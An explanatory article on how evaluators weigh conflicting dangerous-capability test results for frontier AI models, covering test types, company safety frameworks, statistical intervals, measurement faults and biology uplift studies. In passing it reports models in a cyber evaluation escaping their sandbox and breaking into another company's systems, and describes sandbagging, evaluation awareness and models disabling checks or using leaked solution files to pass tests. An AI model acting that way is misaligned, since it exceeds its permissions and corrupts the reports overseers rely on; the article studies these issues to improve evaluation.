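# Weighing Conflicting Test Results When Judging an AI Model's Dangerous Capabilities

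## What do tests of dangerous capabilities measure, and what is decided on them?

In one study, non-experts with help from a frontier AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, found that AI help had no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports both results. Evaluators often face such discordant results, meaning findings on the same hazard that would support different decisions if each stood alone.

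A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run many of these tests on each major model, mostly covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and outside evaluators run more. The developer then uses the results to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Because the tests measure how well the model performs a task, and the decision depends on what somebody could do with it in the world, the developer needs an argument that connects the two.

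In early 2025 Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explained in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that laboratories implicitly relied on low scores, since a model that failed a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. This argument from inability no longer works for the strongest models. By July 2026 OpenAI was treating all three models of its GPT-5.6 family as capable enough in biology and in cyber to need strong safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, safeguards and risk classification.) The argument still applies at the next level up, where the question is whether a model has reached the most dangerous tier.

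### The kinds of test

Five kinds of evidence come up repeatedly in judging dangerous capabilities. Tests that come closer to the actual harm generally cost more and are run less often.

Sets of knowledge questions are among the cheapest tests to run. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy covers knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that might interest someone with bad intentions. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research, including the correction of faulty lab instructions. A computer can mark such tests quickly, so developers can repeat them on every version of a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice from the developers' industry body, describes how developers use these tests to compare models, reasoning that a new model is probably safe if it consistently scores below an older one they already judged safe. The comparison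 gives less reassurance once the new model outscores every older one, which is the case people worry about. Question sets also become less useful as models improve. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting lab instructions, where human experts with internet access score about 79%. Soon after models reach that level, a test becomes saturated, meaning that they score too high for it to distinguish between them. Even a perfect score shows only that the model has the knowledge, not whether a person could use it in a lab.

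Agentic tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it work through many steps alone. In cyber, the usual task is a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. This tests what the model can do, which in cyber is close to the actual harm because real attacks also take place on computers. Still, the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these exercises capture only limited aspects of real cyber threats. Agentic tasks are also harder to run safely. CSIS describes an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

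In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists question the model to find out how much it would help them with a dangerous task. A virologist can follow up a vague answer, or notice that a fluent one would fail in practice. Automated marking is poor at both. However, expert probing takes time, and another virologist might not agree with the resulting judgement.

An uplift trial is an experiment comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not. Of the five kinds of test, it comes closest to measuring how much difference a model makes to misuse, and it is the only one with a built-in control group. A trial with few participants can miss a real effect. Trials can also overstate the risk, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, removing obstacles that a malicious actor would have to overcome. The Frontier Model Forum makes both points,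 and adds that trials may be too expensive to run for every model, so developers might do better to run one periodically and apply its findings to similar models. Trial results therefore tend to lag behind the newest models. The 153-person trial, for example, tested models from mid-2025, so applying its results to a 2026 model is extrapolation.

The last kind of evidence comes from real use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers in November 2026, it said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classed as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Because the target was Firefox itself, there is no question of whether a practice target resembles a real one. The Hugging Face intrusion is also evidence from real use, though nobody planned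 to collect it. The drawback is that a developer who waits for real misuse to learn what a model can do will learn it too late.

How close a test comes to the harm also depends on who would use the model. CSIS counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Help with one difficult design step may be all that a state laboratory lacks, since it already has staff, equipment and materials, but the same help changes little for a novice, who lacks nearly everything. The same test score can therefore mean different things in two threat scenarios.

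The Frontier Model Forum sets out a sequence in which developers combine these tests, though it notes that practice is messier. For a model behind the frontier, comparing scores is usually enough. If it isn't, the developer tests for "bottleneck" abilities, which experts think an attacker would need. If the model shows every bottleneck ability anyone can identify, the developer simulates a large part of the threat from end to end, with an uplift trial or an autonomous attack on a test network.

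### From scores to a decision

A safety framework is a company's published procedure for turning such results into a decision. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause what severe harm, and how. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat model, which is the level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. This threshold is described in words, so a test score can't be compared with it directly. For each automated test, OpenAI therefore also sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that it treats as evidence, but not proof, that the model has reached the capability threshold.

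OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model before deployment. The results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold or that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" to gather slower evidence such as red teaming, outside evaluation or laboratory studies. OpenAI bases the determination on "the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. If all the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model, but it does not have to. The framework contains no rule for weighing a strong exam result against a weak trial result.

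OpenAI is more specific about elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and training to bring out a model's full ability. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might later get the model to do.

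The current wording has two levels, which the table paraphrases.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or with suitable equipment completes the whole production cycle without human intervention |
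| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| Safeguards | Before deployment, with security controls during development | During development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy |

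The High threshold for biology compares what a novice can do with the model to what the novice could do without it, so an uplift trial is a good test of it and a quiz is a poor one. A demonstration repeated on enough hardened systems would meet the Critical threshold for cyber, which involves no such comparison.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divides biology and chemistry along similar lines. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known weapons and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, roughly matching OpenAI's High and the novel-threat half of Critical. The wording can change between reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. Google DeepMind uses much the same system under different names. Its "critical capability levels" are thresholds described in words, and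 its "alert thresholds" are test results that warn that a model may be about to reach one.

OpenAI's framework is also due to be replaced. In version 2, of April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that level for an unreleased model called Astra (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). News that OpenAI was rewriting the framework came on 18 August (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*,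 the company designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite since, although it gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November. So OpenAI apparently designated Astra Critical before making the update that version 2 had promised, and it described the safeguards for Critical in the Astra announcement.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the decision. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may act without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a safety review before a model moves to each next stage and a board committee overseeing the determinations.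 It is less clear who carries out the underlying assessments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Other companies leave more undecided. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say or a veto. Thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation had decades to write its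 rules. They also scored only what companies had written down, which may differ from what companies do. Written commitments are still most of the evidence available for predicting how a company will interpret mixed results, though they allow only weak predictions.

The consequences of a model crossing a threshold can also change. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that version 3 of its policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the complaint and parts of the reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

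Legislators have begun to build on these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework. The Code also calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of each systemic risk, elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could manage, and independent outside evaluators unless an exemption applies.

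For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, commits the company to documenting its risk assessment in a model report, and to reassessing and updating the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. A serious incident could be such a ground. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The document covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but contains no capability tiers for it.

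### Rule-in and rule-out evidence

How much a test result can show depends on whether passing the test is necessary or sufficient for having the capability. Being able to read a number plate at twenty metres is necessary for driving safely, so an examiner can turn away anyone who fails to read it. Passing shows little, because many people with good eyesight have never learned to drive. Driving alone across a busy city is sufficient to show that someone can drive, but a person who stalls halfway may still be able to drive and only have had an unfamiliar car.

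A test can provide rule-out evidence, rule-in evidence, both or neither. Rule-out evidence comes from testing something necessary for the capability, so a failure strongly supports the claim that the model lacks it. Rule-in evidence comes from testing something sufficient for the capability, so a pass strongly supports the claim that the model has it. Real tests are never perfectly necessary or sufficient, so in practice both kinds of evidence are defined by probabilities. Let C mean "the model has the capability". A failed test rules C out well when a capable model would almost always have passed, that is, when P(pass | C) is close to 1. A passed test rules C in well when an incapable model would almost never have passed, that is, when P(pass | not C) is close to 0.

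OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is the probability that a model with the capability passes, P(pass | C). Precision is the probability that a model that passes has the capability, P(C | pass). It depends on how often models without the capability pass, P(pass | not C), and on how likely the capability was before the test. OpenAI claims less for some tests, writing that they can help show that a model has not reached a new threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

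The bottleneck tests are designed as rule-out tests, and they depend on two assumptions. The first is that the bottleneck is real. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, experts agree that thinking up novel biological threats is a bottleneck, but a model that fails at it may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested, and an attacker might combine two models with complementary strengths. The second is that the failure reflects inability rather than refusal, weak elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

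OpenAI made this type of inference about GPT-5.6. It placed the models below Critical in cyber because, in testing, the two stronger ones, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, so ruling that out requires evidence that it fails both. The reported results bear on both, so the inference is reasonable, but it depends on how well the tests elicited the models' capabilities. OpenAI itself says that elicitation gives a lower bound, so a negative result of this kind should probably have an expiry date.

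GPT-6 Cyber is the opposite case. Besides the Firefox flaws, OpenAI credits the model with helping to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, as CNA reported. A model without serious ability would not produce that, so it is very strong rule-in evidence for finding and exploiting unknown flaws. But the definition of Critical also includes the words "without human intervention", and OpenAI's researchers were working with the model, so the counts alone do not show how much of the work the researchers did.

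## Why do tests of the same hazard disagree?

Two tests of the same hazard can disagree by chance, because somebody ran or scored one of them badly, or because they measure different abilities. It makes sense to look for these causes in that order, since each takes more work to check than the last. Anyone can check for chance from the published scores if the developer reports the number of questions. Finding a mistake in running or scoring usually takes access to the test logs. Researchers need results from many models to show that two tests measure different abilities.

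### Chance

Suppose a developer tests a model on two sets of ten hacking tasks, with a 50% success rate as the indicative threshold for each. The model solves 3 tasks in set A and 6 in set B. Set A alone suggests that the model is below the threshold, while set B alone suggests that it is above. But ten tasks are a small sample of those the developer could have chosen, and the model might have done better or worse on another ten.

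A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the score is for this reason. It is a range calculated by a method that, if the developer repeated the test many times, would contain the model's true success rate 95% of the time. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If the model succeeds at a rate p in n attempts, the ends of the interval are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

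where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in 10 give an interval of about 11–60%, and six in 10 give about 31–83%. Both include 50%, so neither score shows which side of the threshold the model is on, and there is no real conflict to explain. A model with a true success rate of 45% on both sets would score at least three tasks apart about one time in four. If the model had solved 30 tasks of 100 and 60 of 100, the intervals would be about 22–40% and just over 50% to 69%, and chance would no longer be a good explanation.

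It is more informative to check whether each test's interval includes that test's own threshold than to compare the two scores, because one set of tasks may be harder.

Even a large test can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold if its score falls very close to it. In *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer who starts to worry when a model answers 25% of questions correctly. A developer who relies on the score alone has to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky, a distinction few people would accept. Narrowing the uncertainty interval to a tenth of a percentage point on either side would take about 720,000 questions. Luettgau and colleagues argue for criteria based on probabilities instead, so that a developer would act on how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold.

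Scores of zero need particular care because the argument that a model lacks a capability often depends on one. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate well above zero. The upper bound is the rate at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time, and solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 26%. For 100 straight failures, the bound falls to about 3%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts. Zero out of ten is therefore weak evidence for ruling out a hazard when an attacker can easily keep trying and one success is enough to do the damage.

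Most published error bars come from a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve, and it can be badly wrong for small samples. For zero successes in ten, it gives an interval of zero width, as if ten failures proved that the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior belief about the success rate and updates it with the results. With a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, 3 successes in 10 give a Bayesian interval of about 11–61%, almost the same as Wilson's.

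Evan Miller of Anthropic had recommended the simpler formula a few months earlier in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), when question-and-answer tests rarely came with error bars. His advice still works for tests with thousands of questions. The paper also addresses the problems of clustered questions and comparisons between models, which matter more for hazard tests.

Questions form a cluster when something they share makes them easy or hard together, as with ten questions about one laboratory procedure. A model that misunderstands the procedure may get all ten wrong, so the ten answers carry less information than answers on ten separate topics. Miller's correction widens the error bars according to how closely the scores within each cluster move together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected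 one, so the test was only as informative as roughly 1,000 unrelated questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's correction gives error bars that are too narrow when there are few clusters. Among the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size. A reader who can't redo the statistics can at least treat the number of separate topics as closer to the test's real size than the number of questions.

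Paired comparison, by contrast, makes a test more informative. When two models answer the same questions, they tend to do badly on the same ones. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so the comparison is more precise when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated. If both models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

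Miller gives an invented example of how chance can look like a disagreement between tests. A model called Galleon beats one called Dreadnought by 2.5 percentage points in mathematics but loses by 3.1 points in coding and 2.7 in multilingual arithmetic, so Dreadnought seems to win two tests out of three. When the models' scores are paired question by question, the 95% interval for the mathematics gap is +1.2 to +3.8 points, but the intervals for the other two gaps include zero. Only Galleon's lead in mathematics is statistically significant. This matters to a developer who clears a new model because it scores no better than an older one that was judged safe, since a lower score on one test and a higher score on another may both be noise.

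Evaluators also need to decide what the error bar should cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that type, and is harder to estimate because the chosen questions might be unusually easy or hard. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to say that they differ in generalized accuracy. A safety decision nearly always needs generalized accuracy, with its wider error bar, because an attacker won't be asking the benchmark's questions.

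Keller and colleagues estimate it with mixed models, which are closely related to the hierarchical models in *HiBayES*. A hierarchical model nests attempts inside questions, questions inside topics and topics inside domains. It also uses results from other tests to help estimate performance on each one, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose a model averages 60% on a family of biology tests, with individual test scores typically within about 18 points of that average. It then gets 1 of 5 questions right on a new test. The standard error on five questions is also about 18 points, so a simple version of the method weights the new score of 20% and the family average of 60% equally, which gives an estimate of 40%. If the model had got 10 of 50 right, the estimate would be about 24%, because a score on 50 questions is much more reliable.

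Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical models keep estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports them, reporting that methods that ignore nesting in the data can produce spurious differences between models, though its stated aim is to get more people to use hierarchical models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package with a more cautious rule, which is to report no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a hierarchical model gets its extra precision from other tests.

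Partial pooling can mislead when results conflict because it assumes that the tests belong to one family. If an evaluator groups a laboratory trial with a dozen written exams, the method will pull the trial's result towards those of the exams and make a real disagreement look smaller than it is.

### Faults in the measurement

If each interval lies entirely above or below its threshold and the results still conflict, the testing may be at fault. Faults in testing can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes most of these faults in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

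**Weak elicitation** is an obvious possible cause when one score is surprisingly low. A model may fail because the prompt confused it, because the evaluator allowed it too little reasoning, or because it lacked a tool that any attacker would have. The company hosting the model can also affect the score, since some hosts run compressed or misconfigured versions. Evaluators can check for weak elicitation by running the same questions again with more effort and comparing the two answers to each question. If the score rises by more than chance would explain, the original result reflected the evaluator's limited effort as well as the model's ability.

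Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator tunes the prompts to the particular questions on the test. To prevent this, NAAIMES recommends setting aside separate questions for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, plus a handful for early exploration. On a 50-question test, that leaves only 10 to 15 questions for the published result, and the interval around a score from 10 questions is very wide. A small hazard test probably needs a different split, but using more questions for tuning still leaves fewer for the final score, which makes it less precise, and writing more expert questions is expensive.

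Tests can also disagree because they allow different numbers of attempts. Some developers report how often a model succeeds on a single try, while others report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has an independent 30% chance on every try at every task, its single-try score is 30% and its pass@10 is 97%. If it always solves the same three tasks in ten and never solves the others, both figures are 30%. Two reports about one model can therefore give very different figures and both be correct. Evaluators can tell which case applies from the logs of individual attempts. Which figure is more relevant depends on the attacker's situation. Pass@10 is the better guide for an attacker who can easily check each result and try again, and the single-try figure is better for one who has only one chance or can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

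Refusals can make a capable model look incapable, and evaluators don't all count them the same way. A model that refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 60 correctly scores 60% if refusals count as wrong answers, but 75% if they are excluded.

| How the evaluator counts refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Not at all | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| As right answers | 80 of 100 | 80% |

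With an indicative threshold of 70%, the raw score of 60% would suggest that the model is safe, while the refusal-adjusted scores of 75% and 80% would suggest that it isn't, even though all three come from the same answers. If the model had answered every question, it would have scored between 60% and 80%. The 75% figure is a guess within that range, and it assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest. That may be wrong, since a model is most likely to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may also be the hardest. The 80% figure is the safest for ruling a capability out, because it counts every refused question as correct.

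A better solution is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does. Even then, somebody should read the answers. NAAIMES warns about subtle refusals, where the model gives an answer that avoids the question instead of declining. A grader may mark such an answer wrong, and then no adjustment for refusals will correct the score. A search for common refusal phrases catches open refusals, but usually only a person or a second model reading the transcript will catch subtle ones.

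**Sandbagging** is harder to detect, because a model that deliberately underperforms may leave no sign of it in its answers. It is closely related to evaluation awareness, in which a model notices cues that it is being tested and changes its behavior. Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and NAAIMES asks evaluators to report this. But a model may be aware without mentioning it, and NAAIMES calls measuring this an open research problem.

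Evaluators can check whether a model is holding back by looking for patterns that inability would not produce. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and a model that merely guessed would get 10 or fewer less than once in a thousand tests. A score that low suggests that the model can recognise the right answers and is avoiding them. Failing easy questions while passing harder ones on the same topic is also suspicious. So is doing much worse on a hazardous task than on a harmless one that needs the same skill, though refusal could also explain that gap. A model that held back only a little would pass all of these checks, so passing them is weak evidence that a model is not holding back.

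**Training on the answers** makes a model look stronger than it is. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then reproduce answers they couldn't have worked out. Evaluators can check for this by comparing a model's score on the public test with its score on new or secret questions of the same difficulty. If the model does clearly worse on the new or secret questions, its public score is less reliable. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

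Models can also find **shortcuts** during a test. In NAAIMES's examples, they search for the answers online, use solution files left in the test environment, or disable checks that would have shown their work was wrong. A score earned this way looks like any other success, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts or have another model scan them. In cyber tests, a shortcut can be hard to classify. Finding a forgotten solution file is no evidence that the model could have solved the intended task, but getting around the test's own restrictions is itself a kind of hacking skill.

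**Flawed grading** can make a score too high or too low. Written answers often have no single correct form, so evaluators increasingly use a language model to mark them. That model may give long answers higher marks, or accept a fluent protocol that an expert would recognise as useless. NAAIMES recommends checking automated marks against human ones on a representative sample. *LLM judges on trial* (AI Security Institute, 2025) offers a statistical framework for assessing how reliable such graders are. Marking the same answers with a second automated grader takes less work, though two graders built on similar models may make the same mistakes.

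Sometimes the scoring formula is the problem, even when the grader works correctly. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an example in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the records labelled "unsafe" really are) with recall (how many of the unsafe records the model finds). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a fake model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.690. That beat five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. Anyone can repeat this check on another test by giving the scorer constant or random answers and looking at the resulting score.

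A test suffers from **saturation** when it has become so easy that models without the dangerous capability also pass. Unlike with these other faults, every individual mark may be correct, but P(pass | not C), the term used earlier for rule-in evidence, has risen towards 1. The developer can check for saturation by giving the test to older models that it has already judged to be below the capability threshold. If they pass too, a new model's pass adds almost no evidence of the capability, and it doesn't really conflict with a failure on a harder test. A test can also be so hard that every model fails, including any that could already help an attacker.

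### Real differences between abilities

When two tests are both large enough and well run but still disagree, the most likely explanation is that they measure different things. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues draw on the theory of psychological testing to distinguish a criterion, which one can measure directly, from a construct, which one can only infer. For example, accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

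In their example, an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer textbook algebra questions, but much weaker evidence for the far broader claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. So validity depends on the claim as well as the test, and a test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one.

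Likewise, a high score on a virology exam supports the claim that the model can answer written questions about virology. The claim that it gives a novice meaningful help in making a weapon also depends on whether the novice asks the right questions, understands the answers, notices mistakes and has the manual skill to carry out the work. A laboratory trial tests most of this, but an exam tests very little of it. The two results conflict only if someone uses both to answer the broad question. Writing a feasible protocol and completing the work are also different tasks, so AI help could improve one without changing the other.

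Exams written for people can also mislead when given to a language model. Someone who does well on a virology exam has usually spent years in laboratories, so the exam can stand in for practical skill that it never tests. A language model may have the written knowledge without that skill, so outscoring experts on the exam does not imply that it would be better than them at the job. Models also have difficulty with different questions than people do. When NIST researchers analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to how difficult the models found each question, though the researchers note that the writers' labels may also be inaccurate for humans.

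Convenience affects which abilities developers test. NAAIMES points out that automating marking favours abilities that a machine can score. Developers therefore have many results on knowledge and few on practical help, so a count of results for and against a dangerous capability would mostly reflect which abilities are easy to mark.

Researchers can check whether two tests measure the same ability, or construct, by giving both to many models and comparing the results. If they do, models that do well on one test should do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. When tests measure different constructs, a model should be able to do well on one and poorly on the other, which is called discriminant validity. A common measure of agreement is the Spearman rank correlation, which is +1 if the tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and around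 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Wang and colleagues, who are independent researchers, audited four benchmarks of AI agents' safety in this way, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. Besides R-Judge, the benchmarks were AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers 18 models on the other three benchmarks.

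The models' rankings differed greatly between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, where it got only 4% right, and close to the worst on InjecAgent. A developer looking for the "safest" model would have chosen a different one with each benchmark. Wang and colleagues object to using one score in place of another, but they don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid, since they test different behaviour.

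With seven models, the disagreement seemed to follow a pattern. The correlation between AgentHarm and the R-Judge measure was −0.64, as if models that refused harmful tasks were also prone to false alarms. With 18 models it was +0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even with all 18, leaving out one developer at a time moves the result anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. Checks for convergent validity therefore have a small-sample problem too, because their sample size is the number of models rather than the number of questions.

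One pair of tests did agree. Across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of +0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. The 95% interval, found by resampling the developers, is wide (+0.17 to +0.97). Convergent validity would predict this agreement, since both tests measure harmful compliance. Saturation can hide such agreement. On an earlier version of the jailbreak test with a single prompt template, half of the 22 models tied for the top score because they refused every request, and the correlation was only +0.50. Averaging over three templates broke the tie.

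The audit's findings apply only partly to dangerous-capability evaluations, because its benchmarks mostly measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. AgentHarm gives the same safe score to a model that refuses a harmful task and to one that tries and fails. That may be good enough for someone choosing a model to deploy, but it would be a serious fault in a capability test, because changing the prompt can remove a refusal and leave the ability intact. Llama-3.1-8B's excellent result could reflect refusals, failed attempts or both.

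Capability tests should also agree with each other more than these benchmarks do, since a generally stronger model tends to improve on all of them. In the audit's one comparison of this type, Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into a single score, which had a correlation of +0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks across 20 models. The relationship is clear, but the knowledge score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the models' ranks on the retail tasks. Those tasks are very different from laboratory work, and each model did them only once, so the correlation is at best a rough guide to how well a biology exam might predict practical help.

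Even a perfect rank correlation would not make two tests interchangeable for a safety decision. It compares only the order of the models, so it does not show where the danger starts. Suppose that each new model beats the last on both a virology exam and a laboratory trial. The correlation is +1, but the current model may be far above the exam's threshold and still give novices no measurable help in the laboratory. To learn how exam scores correspond to real help, a developer would need trial results for several models of different strengths, but trials are so expensive that most models never get one. For now, experts mostly have to judge how large the gap is between passing the exam and helping a novice.

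## How do the biology results conflict, and what was concluded from them?

*Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (OpenAI, January 2024) describes a study in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered written questions about creating a biological threat. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but OpenAI doubted that significance was a good way to measure risk. If a developer treated a non-significant result as proof of safety, it could clear a model more easily by recruiting fewer people.

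The conflict has since grown. Models now outscore virologists on written tests and help novices do the same, but the largest laboratory trial found little benefit from using models.

### The written and computer-based results

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), produced by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is one of the three most common benchmarks in developers' biology testing, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Its questions are about what has gone wrong in a difficult virology experiment, and they often include a photograph. SecureBio intends the answers to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

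The experts' score looks low because the marking is strict. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no others. If a question has five statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right. With 91% accuracy per statement, the score would be about 62%, close to the 61% that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). So the model clearly outscored the experts, but "nearly three times the expert score" exaggerates how much more accurate it is.

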